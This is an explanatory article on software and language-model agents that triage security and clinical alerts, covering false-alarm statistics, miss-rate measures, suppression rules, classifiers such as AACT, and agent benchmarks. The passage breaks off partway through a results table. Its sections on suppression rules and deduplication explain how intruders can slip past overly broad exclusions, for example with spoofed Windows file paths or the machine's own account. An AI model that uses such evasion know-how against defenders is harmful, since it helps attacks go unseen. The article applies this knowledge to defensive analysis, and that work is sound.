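# Automated and AI Triage of Routine Alerts in Security and Clinical Monitoring

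## What alert triage is and which errors matter

Alert triage means sorting automatic warnings into those a person should look at and those no one needs to see. An alert is a notice from a detector that something may be wrong. For example, a program watching a computer network has matched a suspicious pattern, or a bedside monitor in a hospital has measured a heart rate outside its limits. Hospitals call an audible or displayed alert an alarm. In both settings, detectors produce more alerts than the staff can examine, and most need no action, so organisations put software between the detectors and the people. This triage layer may be a few fixed rules, a trained statistical model or an agent built on a large language model. It can escalate an alert by passing it to a person for a decision, or close it without a person looking.

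Staff also miss real alerts when no triage software is involved. In 2013 a detection tool caught the malware that stole card data from the American retailer Target. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that the company's security team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. In 2010 the press reported that a patient at an American medical centre had died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit could recall hearing. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) quotes the federal investigators' finding that alarm fatigue, the dulling of response under constant alarms, contributed to the death. The fair comparison for a triage layer is therefore with overloaded staff. But the layer also adds an error of its own, because nobody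 gets the chance to notice an alert that it closes by mistake.

### Two alerts, from detector to decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and investigates security alerts. Suppose a researcher's account logs in at three in the morning from a country it has never logged in from before, and a detection rule produces an alert. The alert goes to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects alerts from many tools, along with system logs and background data such as vulnerability scans, and combines related alerts. A tier-1 analyst, usually a junior member of the team, then reviews the result. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues described asking whether the activity was still going on and which processes were running on the server. For a login, the analyst would also want to know whether the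 researcher is travelling and what the account did next. If the answers are satisfactory, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise, it goes to tier 2 or 3 for a longer investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review. Wrongly closing an alert at tier 1 can therefore let an attack continue.

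Logins are hard to triage. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied the security operations center (SOC) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose legitimate users connect from all over the world. Stolen credentials were the most common means of entry in the 227 successful attacks the SOC documented between 2002 and 2022. The SOC had trouble writing rules to detect their use, because a thief with a valid password looks much like a researcher logging in from abroad.

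The clinical alert starts with a bedside monitor. Five electrodes on the patient's chest give the monitor seven electrical views of the heart, called leads, and many intensive-care patients also have an oxygen sensor or a pressure line in an artery. One alarm is for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that begins in the heart's lower chambers and can stop the heart from pumping properly. On the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, this alarm sounds when the software counts six or more ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or faster. A nurse then has seconds to decide whether it is an emergency.

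The researchers show one true and one false case. In the true one, the arterial pressure falls to near zero while the rhythm lasts. In the false one, six of the seven leads show what looks like a lethal rhythm, but the seventh shows an ordinary heartbeat, and the pressure and oxygen traces pulse at the ordinary rate. The patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen normally displays two leads, and the one with the ordinary heartbeat was not among them, so a nurse who looked only at the heart traces there would have seen what looked convincingly like an emergency.

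An implanted heart monitor is a small recorder under the skin of the chest. When its software detects a suspicious rhythm, it stores a short recording and sends it to a clinic, where someone may read it hours or days later. The reader usually has a single electrical trace and no blood pressure signal to check it against.

### Real, false and non-actionable alerts

A real alert reports an event that someone should act on. A false alert reports an event that did not happen, like the toothbrush tachycardia. A non-actionable alert correctly reports an event that requires no action. Security analysts often call these benign triggers. One analyst gave Alahmadi and colleagues the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. The rule is always right, but many companies run outdated Java and know it. Non-actionable alerts can be hard to distinguish from false ones. Another customer of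 the same analyst's SOC sold a folding table under a name containing the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The rule matched the text correctly, but the alert was false under the definitions here because there was no attack.

Clinical researchers make the same distinctions. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) sorts alarms into three groups: technically false, correct but clinically irrelevant, and correct and relevant. According to the summary in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025), the international standard for medical alarm systems, IEC 60601-1-8, treats an alarm as actionable if an intervention to prevent or counteract physiological deterioration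 is expected within a time window set by the alarm's priority.

The ventricular tachycardia alarms studied by Drew and colleagues show how much this second cut removes. Of 3,861 such alarms, 3,352 were false, 502 were true, and a few could not be classified. One patient accounted for 334 of the true alarms, and that patient's implanted device ended each episode automatically. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or longer, and all 12 were life-threatening. Under the treatment guideline, shorter episodes do not need rhythm drugs. So roughly one alarm in 320 met the test for treatment, though this test is narrow because it covers only drugs.

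A false alert can often be recognised from the signal itself, for example by a clean lead or a steady pulse. This doesn't work for a non-actionable alert, because the signal is correct and the reason to ignore it lies in local circumstances. One SOC in the interviews of Alahmadi and colleagues investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, didn't know the cause either. Yang and colleagues ranked outside addresses by the number of days on which they attacked the SOC. The top address, with 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented.

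On a ward, the fact missing from an alarm may be the patient's history. One patient had long-standing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that the staff already knew about. It set off 15,296 alarms, and a heart rate that hovered around the hospital's default limit of 130 set off another 15,433. The patient's alarms averaged 211 an hour for six days, and changing the alarm settings for this patient would have stopped most of them.

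Labelling alerts after the event is also difficult, because the alert doesn't contain the context needed to judge it. Klopfenstein and colleagues match alarm logs against records of ventilation and medication, and count an alarm as actionable if staff intervened appropriately soon afterwards. The method can cover millions of alarms, but if staff wrongly ignored an alarm, it labels that alarm non-actionable, and a model trained on such labels could learn to ignore similar alarms.

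Failed attacks are also an awkward class of security alert. Yang and colleagues classify them separately from true attacks and benign triggers. Most are automated scans that a router blocks, and nobody needs to act on them. But they can still be useful. An attacker who broke into one of the centre's servers in November 2021 had scanned its network on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert.

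### How many alerts, and how many of them are false

The best-known figure for false alarms in security, 99%, is one lead analyst's estimate. "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," the analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, who interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs and concluded that most of that 99% were benign triggers. They also ran a separate survey of 20 practitioners, a sample so small that the range of answers is more informative than any average. In that survey, 45% received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some in large enterprises received over 100,000 with fewer than 20 analysts. One respondent found a threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found a legitimate alert in one of every four.

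Yang and colleagues counted alerts from logs rather than surveying people. Their SOC's network monitor produced 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022, about 135,000 a day in the first period and 25,000 a day in the second. By the second period, a router was automatically blocking some of the sources, which dealt with 44.9% of that period's alerts. That left 13,764 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 per member.

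For the 14.4 million alerts of the second period the researchers also worked out causes:

| Cause | Share of alerts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.9% | 7.06 million |
| Failed attacks | 27.4% | 3.95 million |
| Unknown | 23.7% | 3.42 million |
| True attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

The table has no row for false alerts. They are counted among the unknowns, along with unrecognised benign triggers and possibly attacks that the SOC missed, so even this unusually careful count doesn't show what share of alerts were false. It covers only network alerts at one research centre with an open network, and results could be quite different at a bank with a strict firewall.

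In intensive care, Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult units in San Francisco for 31 days in March 2013. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages; 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types and found 88.8% false. This sample was half a percent of all the alarms, and one patient with a weak signal in most leads contributed 45% of it, yet writers often quote the 88.8% as if it described all intensive-care alarms. The false share also varied widely by type, from 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm of cardiac arrest, to 96.7% for slow ventricular rhythms. A triage layer that treated every arrhythmia alarm as 89% likely to be false would greatly overestimate the chance that a ventricular fibrillation alarm, the deadliest type, was false.

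Chromik and colleagues quote the range of 72% to 99% for patient monitoring from earlier work, and it combines false and non-actionable alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives the same range for older studies and up to 94% for more recent reviews. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* attributes a similar range, 85% to 99%, to a 2013 notice by the Joint Commission, the American body that accredits hospitals.

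The figures change when a study separates the categories of alarm. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports a count by Lawless, in which intensive-care staff logged 2,176 alarms in a week: 68% were false, 26% came from the staff's own handling of the patient or equipment, and 5% led to a change in therapy. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were "valid" and only 15.3% were false. A valid alarm may still need no action, so both kinds of count can be accurate.

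Newer studies provide stronger evidence on the number of alarms than on the share that are actionable. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* found averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four groups of units, including 11 to 16 red alarms, the critical grade. Klopfenstein and colleagues counted 13.5 million alarm starts in intensive care at the Charité hospital in Berlin between August 2019 and June 2021, but the logs were complete for only one unit. They rely on earlier studies for the actionable share, which those studies put below 23%, and note that no public dataset records whether an alarm led to an intervention.

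### How much to hand over

Reviews tend to sort triage software by technique or by function. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses four functions: filtering alerts, prioritising them, correlating them into incidents, and helping analysts with generated text. How much a person still sees matters more to someone who must answer for the result, and sorting by that gives five levels of delegation.

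| Level | The suspicious login | The ventricular tachycardia alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Add information | The layer attaches the account's usual locations and later activity | The screen shows all seven leads and the pressure trace |
| Reorder the queue | The alert moves down the analyst's list | The alarm gets a lower priority and a milder tone |
| Delay | The layer waits for the user to confirm the login | The monitor waits to see whether the rhythm lasts |
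| Close with a visible record | The alert goes, with a reason, to a list that analysts can open | A silent text message appears on the screen |
| Close unseen | The alert disappears | Neither sound nor text appears |

The steps are less distinct in practice than in a table. Reordering removes nothing from the queue, but if nobody finishes the list, the alerts at the bottom are effectively closed. Ndichu and colleagues measure this with the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which no one reaches a decision.

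Delay likewise closes every alert whose cause ends before the waiting time does, which is sometimes desirable. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen sensors, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. In the San Francisco cardiac unit, 91% of the alarms for a shift in one segment of the heart trace ended within a minute, while the usual criterion for poor blood supply to the heart requires a change lasting at least a minute. The same one-minute wait would be indefensible for a ventricular fibrillation alarm.

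Hospitals have worked at the fourth level for years, mostly without calling it triage. The silent messages in San Francisco made up 85% of all alarms, and fixed settings determined which alarms were silent. The later usefulness of a record of silent alerts depends on what it keeps. To save space, the network monitor that Yang and colleagues studied merged each attacker's scans into a single alert that didn't list the machines scanned. The researchers had to search connection logs to recover the targets, and the SOC deletes those logs after two years.

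### Three measures and a worked example

Call the number of alerts N and the number of real ones R. The layer closes C alerts, and M of those were real. Three ratios then describe its work:

- Miss rate = M ÷ R, the share of real alerts that the layer closes. Statisticians call it the false-negative rate.
- Negative predictive value = (C − M) ÷ C, the share of closed alerts that were in fact not real.
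- Review load = (N − C) ÷ N, the share of all alerts that the layer sends to people.

Take 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real. The layer closes 9,000, including 4 real ones.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4 | 8,996 | 9,000 |
| Escalated | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The negative predictive value is 8,996 ÷ 9,000, or 99.96%. The miss rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the first and leave out the second.

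Almost any triage layer would score well on the first measure, the share of closed alerts that were false alarms. Software that closed 9,000 of these 10,000 alerts at random would on average close 9 of the 10 real ones and still score 99.9%, as would software that closed everything. A perfect layer would score only a tenth of a percentage point higher. The share of real alerts among the closed ones (M ÷ C) equals the miss rate (M ÷ R) multiplied by the ratio of real alerts to closed alerts (R ÷ C). When real alerts are very rare, that product is tiny whatever the miss rate is.

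Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The layer in the example classifies 90.02% of alerts correctly, but one that closed all 10,000 would score 99.9%.

Real alerts are rarer than this in the Illinois data. Closing all 14.4 million alerts would have given a negative predictive value of 99.99%, counting only the known true attacks as real. Closing all the ventricular fibrillation alarms in San Francisco, where two in three were true, would have given a value of 32%. Negative predictive values from two settings are therefore hard to compare without knowing how common real alerts were in each.

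A miss rate should be reported with the review load, because a triage layer can avoid all misses by escalating every alert. Tsegai and colleagues report both for the agents they test, and Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging filters by how much they shorten the queue at a fixed false-negative rate. In the example, the review load is 10%, and staff check 1,000 alerts to find 6 real ones, or about 167 for each. Clinical papers use similar measures. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* reports alarms per bed per day and the "number needed to evaluate", which is the number of alarms staff check for each real one. This number is higher when real alerts are rare, even if the classifier is good. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a classifier that catches every real alert and wrongly flags 1% of the rest still sends staff about 100 harmless alerts for each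 real one.

The miss rate is the hardest of the three to obtain. An operator can read N and C off the system, but M stays unknown until someone examines closed alerts, usually a sample, and judges them correctly. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of one SOC on real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. The Illinois data may also leave many real alerts uncounted. If only one in a thousand of its unknown alerts came from an attack, that would add about 3,400 real alerts to the 1,114 on record.

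The ratio also counts every miss equally, however harmful it is, and it depends on the unit of counting. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, which produced 1,101, 12 and 1 of them. A layer that closed only the 13 alerts from the two smaller attacks would have a miss rate of 1.2% but would miss two of the three attacks. A layer that closed all but one of the 1,101 alerts and escalated the other 14 would have a miss rate of 98.7%, yet an analyst would receive at least one alert from every attack. The unit matters in hospital counts too, since the 12 sustained ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco came from six patients.

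## Closing security alerts with fixed rules and trained classifiers

The simplest triage layer is a list of hand-written conditions, called suppression rules or exclusions, that each describe a pattern the security team knows to be harmless. An analyst typically writes one after closing the same alert many times for the same reason.

### A suppression rule, narrow and broad

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) describes a case from SigmaHQ, a public repository of detection rules that many security products draw on. One of its rules raises an alert when someone deletes or disables any of seven important scheduled tasks in Windows, including tasks for Defender antivirus, disk encryption and System Restore. Defender upgrades also remove Defender's tasks and then put them back, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion for account names ending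 in a dollar sign, which marks the machine's own account rather than a person's.

A team that wanted to close only the upgrade alerts could write:

```
CLOSE the alert if ALL of these are true:
    detection rule   is          "Important Scheduled Task Deleted"
    task name        contains    \Windows\Windows Defender\
    account name     ends with   $
OTHERWISE escalate it
```

The software compares each new alert with the three lines, and an alert that fails any of them goes to an analyst.

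The published exclusion lacks the middle line, so it covers all seven tasks, although the reason for it concerned only Defender. Malware that has gained system-level rights also acts under the machine's account. If it deletes the System Restore task, Windows stops making scheduled restore points and nobody gets an alert. Dhananjeyan and U consider the fix proportionate, and an intruder without system rights gains nothing from it, but the extra line would have taken little effort to add.

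Even the narrow version closes the alert when such malware removes Defender's own tasks. A stricter version would also check that a Defender upgrade had just run on that machine and that the tasks came back. A Sigma rule can't do this because it evaluates one log record at a time, but a triage layer with access to other logs can. Putting the condition in the triage layer can also leave a closed alert that someone can check later, whereas an exclusion inside the detection rule prevents the alert from being created.

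File names often make an exclusion too broad. For example, an exclusion might cover any program whose path ends in `\Windows\System32\csrss.exe`, a genuine Windows component. An intruder with no special rights can create `Windows\System32` folders inside a user's own directory and put a program named `csrss.exe` there, and the exclusion will match it. Of the 5,336 file-path values that Dhananjeyan and U classified, an unprivileged program could satisfy 64.1% by choosing a suitable file name. The researchers would start a review with the 12.3% that an unprivileged program could satisfy and that were also broad, covering whole folders or wildcard patterns. Only 18.4% named a specific file in a protected location.

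SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so a single company's exclusions may differ. But a company's analysts face the same pressure or worse, and Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways overloaded analysts cope. Broad exclusions also tend to stay in place, since SigmaHQ's maintainers added 5.4 exclusions for each one they withdrew.

### Merging repeats and running playbooks

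Deduplication removes an alert from the queue when it matches an earlier one. The software builds a key from a few fields, such as the machine, the detection rule and a five-minute window. The first alert with a given key opens a record, and later ones only raise its count. *CT0* (2026), an evaluation of a trained security model, grouped a public test set this way, reducing 1,588,769 alerts to 47,064 records.

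A key with too few fields can hide an attack. Suppose the key contains only the rule and the machine, and the window is one day. A backup job sets off the rule at eight in the morning, and an analyst closes the record as harmless. In the afternoon an intruder sets off the same rule on the same machine, but this only raises the count on the closed record from one to two. Adding the account and the command to the key would prevent this but would create more records.

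An automated playbook is a script that gathers evidence before it decides. For the researcher's login from an unfamiliar country, it might run as follows:

1. Check whether the researcher has booked travel to that country.
2. Ask the researcher to confirm the login on a registered phone.
3. Look for later signs of misuse, such as a new mail-forwarding rule or a large download.
4. Close the alert if all three results are reassuring, and otherwise escalate it with the results attached.

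Each answer is only as reliable as its source. For example, an intruder who controls the user's phone will confirm the login. The script also needs a rule for failed queries. If the travel system is offline and the script treats a missing answer as reassuring, it will close alerts it never checked. The same kind of query can also run before a language-model agent starts, as it does at the security company Elastic.

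### How a classifier learns from analysts

Fixed rules can't cover every harmless pattern, and some alerts are harmless only at one company or only for a few weeks. A trained classifier instead estimates how an analyst would handle a new alert, based on how analysts handled similar ones.

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe such a system in daily use at Sophos, which runs a SOC for many customers. When Sophos analysts take an alert seriously, they add it to an investigation, which goes to the customer with advice on what to do. Alerts they leave out are immediately labeled "benign". AACT learns from these decisions, so it predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, which isn't quite the same as whether an attack took place.

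Most of AACT's inputs are summaries of past decisions. The system assigns each alert to a category, based on the detection rule or the alert's title, then calculates what share of recent alerts in that category analysts chose to investigate. If they investigated 2 of the last 200, the input is 0.01. AACT calculates this share over one, seven and thirty days, for the customer and for all customers together. It makes the same calculation for every account or machine named in the alert and takes the highest value. Other inputs include the time since the customer last had an alert of this category and how late in an attack the reported technique usually comes.

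For an alert's source address, AACT uses only the record of how analysts have recently handled alerts involving that address, not the address itself. An address can be dangerous one week and harmless the next, so a model that had memorised it would need frequent retraining.

The classifier calculates a score between 0 and 1 from these inputs. It uses gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. AACT closes alerts that score below a cut-off and sorts the rest by score for the analysts.

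The choice of cut-off strongly affects how many alerts a classifier wrongly closes. Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT on 474,034 alerts, of which analysts had investigated 161,886, and always trained the model on alerts older than the test alerts. With a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 78% of the alerts that analysts investigated and would have closed the other 22%. A cut-off that reduced this share to 1.5% allowed it to close only 34% of all the alerts.

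### AACT in service

The live system processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, or roughly 1.9 million. Fixed filters and deduplication had already removed other alerts.

Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36% for AACT. They sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT was about to close, and counted an alert as a false negative if an analyst judged it worth investigating. They also used the analysts' labels on this sample for training, and excluded alerts that AACT had closed by itself from the training data.

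The paper doesn't spell out what the 1.36% is a percentage of. A sample of closed alerts directly gives the share of them that were real, but the miss rate also requires a count of the real alerts that reached analysts. In the six months of data from which the test set came, analysts investigated about 13.5% of all alerts. If the same was true of the 3.1 million, the two readings give very different results:

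| If 1.36% is the share of | Real alerts closed in six months | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that AACT closed | About 5,800 | 1.36% |
| Closed alerts that were real | About 25,700 | About 6% |

The offline tests use the ordinary miss rate, which makes the first row more likely. Turcotte and colleagues also report that each customer had fewer than one wrongly closed alert a week, but this fits either row if Sophos had enough customers (about 220 for the first, about 1,000 for the second). The sample represented every alert category equally, so rare categories counted for more than they do in the real stream. An overall rate should correct for that, but the paper doesn't mention a correction.

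Most of the misses probably did little harm, because in all but at least two cases the attack behind the missed alert also produced other alerts that AACT handled correctly. The count is a minimum because the team could check only the misses that someone had found. Turcotte and Labrèche work for Sophos, so the company was measuring its own product. Their results are still more informative than most such measurements, because people examined some of the alerts that the system had marked for closing.

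### When the analyst was wrong

AACT missed two attacks outright, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts. This is a general weakness of learning from past decisions. The SOC employees whom Moosmann and colleagues tested misjudged some of their own workplace's alarms, and a classifier trained on such decisions will learn some of the mistakes.

Wrong dismissals are more likely than wrong escalations to remain in the training data. An alert in an investigation gets further review, and the customer sees it too, but a dismissed alert is labeled benign at once and may never be reviewed again. This is a problem for software meant to dismiss alerts.

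At Sophos, customers report most mislabelled alerts, and the corrections usually arrive before the next training run. Errors are more likely to affect the live counts, which include each new decision within five minutes. If an analyst wrongly dismisses the only alert of a certain category that a customer has had that month, the customer's investigation rate for that category becomes zero. If the same intruder triggers another alert of that category an hour later, it will probably get a lower score than if the analyst had judged the first one correctly.

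The calculation uses zero for a category that the customer has never had before, the same value it uses for one that analysts have always dismissed. Other inputs, such as the rate at other customers, can help distinguish the two. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical estimate for missing history would be more principled. They also suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to categories on which several analysts have agreed.

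Neither remedy would help with a mistake that the whole team shares. If analysts habitually dismiss a certain kind of attack, they will dismiss it in the quality sample too, and the measured false-negative rate will stay low.

### Other classifiers, before and since

DeepCASE (Van Ede et al., 2022) reduces labelling work by grouping alerts before analysts label them. A neural network processes the sequence of alerts on a machine, and the software clusters similar sequences. Analysts read about ten sequences from a cluster, then label the whole cluster. The software can then automatically close a new sequence that matches a cluster labelled harmless, but it gives no score to a sequence that matches no cluster.

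Turcotte and colleagues compared the two systems on public data from simulated attacks on eight test networks. AACT missed 9.0% of attack alerts and DeepCASE missed 33.0%, but the DeepCASE figure counts unscored attack alerts as misses. DeepCASE left about 8,600 of the 127,000 test alerts unscored, and three-quarters of those came from attacks. Among the alerts it scored, it missed 6.8% of attack alerts. In practice, an unscored alert would stay open for a person to review, so the 33.0% figure overstates how dangerous DeepCASE is.

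The test also suggests that much of AACT's performance comes from having recent, correct analyst decisions. The researchers simulated analysts who labelled every alert correctly within 16 minutes. A crude baseline, which used only the share of recent alerts in the same category that had been labelled malicious, missed 12.4%, not much worse than AACT. *CT0* used alerts from the same public collection but gave its model only alert signatures and rough counts, with no record of recent decisions. Allowed to keep a quarter of the alert groups for review, the model kept 6.0% of those connected with attacks. Random selection would have kept about 25%, and ranking groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4%. The two studies count different units, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

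*That Escalated Quickly*, by Gelman and colleagues (2023), also used analysts' decisions as labels. The model's inputs included the number and average severity of other alerts on the same machine or account. The paper reports that the model suppressed 54% of false positives at a detection rate of 95.1%.

*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) groups alerts by the command that started the program behind each one, because harmless software tends to start with the same command again and again. Among 102 million alerts from customers of the software company Broadcom, 1,638 groups accounted for 54.5% of the total. An attacker can imitate a common command, so a match isn't enough to dismiss an alert. The system also compares 28 other properties, such as the program's digital signature and the user's name, with what is normal for the group. Alerts outside any group get a score based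 on how rare they are.

Broadcom's experts labelled two sets of alerts for the test. Carbon Filter removed 82.5% of the false alerts in the first set and 84% in the second. It removed none of the malicious alerts in the first set but 5.7% of those in the second. In their introduction, Oliver and colleagues give the loss as "0.1% or less" of malicious alerts. That figure instead matches the share of removed alerts that were malicious, which was 0.08% in the second set (58 of 68,381).

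Even the 5.7% is uncertain. The researchers duplicated alerts to imitate real proportions, and the 1,003 malicious alerts in the second set were copies of 88. The first set had 32 distinct malicious alerts, and a filter that misses one malicious alert in twenty would still catch all 32 about one time in five. The researchers also dropped alerts from the first set when their experts disagreed about the label, and those may well have been the hardest to classify.

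Inam, Oliver and colleagues (2025) presented a later version of *Carbon Filter* at a conference in October 2025. They argue that tracing the full history behind every alert is too slow for products that process events as a continuous stream. Other researchers have moved towards agents that look up evidence for each alert. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes such agents, acknowledges that systems like AACT reduce work with few misses, but argues that purely statistical models can fail on new patterns and need a large, well-maintained history.

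### Ranking instead of closing

A layer can also leave every alert in the queue and change only the order. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe how Microsoft's Defender product does this for incidents, which are groups of related alerts. The system breaks an incident into components, such as its severity, the detectors involved and whether it affects an important machine. The score is a sum over these components:

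score = sum of (rarity × frequency)

Rarity is log((N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)), where N is the number of past incidents and n is the number that contained the component. With a million past incidents, a component that appeared in 100 of them gets about four times the weight of one that appeared in 100,000. Frequency counts how often the component appears within the incident, and each repeat adds less than the one before. Microsoft's researchers then reduce the weight of components that are rare but uninformative. A component the system has never seen adds nothing until the next daily training run.

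Freitas and colleagues say that the system doesn't determine whether an incident is real. In an expert review covering 1,000 organisations, 92.8% of the incidents ranked in the top ten deserved high priority. Analysts interacted with alert details 5.8% more and viewed them 17.5% more often than with sorting by severity. The study did not measure how many attacks were ranked further down the list, which matters because large organisations may never resolve 51% of their incidents, according to earlier work that Freitas and colleagues cite.

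In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested risk-based alerting, a method that needs no training data. It adds up weak signals about the same machine or user. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be unremarkable, but all three on one machine within a day could mean an infection. Usually, an analyst gets an alert only when the total passes a threshold. Uetz and colleagues instead used the method to rank alerts. An alert scores higher if its rule is severe, if many alerts or many different kinds occur close together, if its type is rare, and if it doesn't recur at regular intervals.

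They measured how well this ranking separated attack alerts from false ones in eight datasets, drawn from four test environments and one company network with a simulated attack. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so random ordering would score 0.5. Risk-based ranking averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for sorting by severity. In a queue with 10,000 false alerts, an attack alert would on average have 800 of them above it instead of 2,800. Despite this large improvement, an analyst who can read only 100 alerts a day might still not reach the attack alert.

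Neither ranking study reports what analysts missed, so none of these results shows that ranking is safer than closing. Ranking mistakes can still be corrected, though, because new evidence can move an incident back up the queue. Ranking best suits a team that can get through most of its queue.

### Matching the method to the alert

A fixed rule suits an alert with one known cause that the software can verify from details an intruder can't easily fake. A classifier is the better choice when the same alert is harmless at one customer and serious at another, but it needs a steady supply of recent decisions, preferably from several analysts, and a way to find the analysts' mistakes.

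| Alert | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An antivirus upgrade removes and restores its own tasks | Rule | The upgrade log can confirm the cause |
| The team's own test scanner probes the network | Rule | The scanner has a known address and schedule |
| A common administration tool runs, with different uses at each customer | Classifier | Many recent decisions exist, and they differ by customer |
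| A detector raises an alert type that the customer has never had | Neither | There is no known cause and no local history |
| A valid password arrives from a new country | Neither | A thief and a traveller can produce the same record |
| The alert comes from the only rule covering an attack technique | Neither, unless the cause can be verified | No other rule for that technique can make up for a miss |

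The last row describes a common situation. Dhananjeyan and U found that 84 of the 329 attack techniques covered in SigmaHQ had exactly one rule. Maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions from those rules than from rules for techniques that other rules also covered. For the login, the missing evidence is outside the alert. A playbook can collect it if someone anticipated the right questions. Otherwise, an analyst has to work out what to ask.

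## Closing security alerts with language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model chooses each query after reading the result of the last one, so it can follow up something nobody anticipated, whereas a playbook runs the queries its author planned. The model only reads and writes text. The software around it supplies the alert and a list of tools, such as a log search or a directory of machine owners. When the model writes a request for a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This continues until the model writes a verdict or runs out of permitted requests. The software then closes or escalates the alert.

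### One investigation from start to finish

*WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes an agent that worked on real alerts in a company's SOC. One alert was triggered when an administrator removed an account from Enterprise Admins, the most powerful group of accounts on a Windows network. The agent searched for similar alerts and found 13 removals that had occurred within two seconds, but no additions. Twelve of the accounts were in the folder for deactivated users. The thirteenth belonged to a vulnerability scanner, which should never have had such privileges. The administrator's other activity over the previous 48 hours looked ordinary. But the agent couldn't find the start of the administrator's session, so it couldn't tell which computer the commands had come from.

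The agent escalated the alert after nine steps and just under five minutes. The removals looked like an overdue clean-up, but former employees had kept top-level access for about three years, and someone needed to look into that. A second model's review supported the verdict and identified the session record as the only important evidence missing. Someone using the administrator's stolen password could have left the same traces.

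Zane's agent sums up its findings in a score that starts at about 50, rises with signs of an attack and falls with signs of harmless activity. The agent closes an alert only if the score ends below 30. This one scored 45. Of the 60 alerts in the trial, fixed rules closed 9 and the agent closed another 11. It sent 32 to human review and classified 8 as attacks. Analysts rated 54 of the 60 results as correct and useful. But the analysts had chosen which alerts to submit, and 20 closed alerts are too few to show how often the agent would close an alert about a real attack.

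### Five agents on 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH test to measure how often agents make that mistake. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a test network into a working SIEM. During those days an attacker searched the web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in the website software WordPress, scanned other services, and gained higher privileges on a machine. The researchers sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were related to the attack. Most of the other 1,022 came from successful mail logins, encrypted connections and generic network events.

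Each agent received one alert at a time with no evidence attached. It could look up related alerts, search for a user or an address, count alerts, look for unusual patterns and identify a machine. An earlier test, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), was easier in this respect because it gave the models a recording of the relevant network traffic. In one set of 100 alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 true alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones.

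Five common ways of organising an agent all did badly on ALERT-BENCH. Each used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Approach | How it investigates | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three queries, then gives a verdict | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 51.1% |
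| ReAct | Makes up to five queries, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 | 51.6% |
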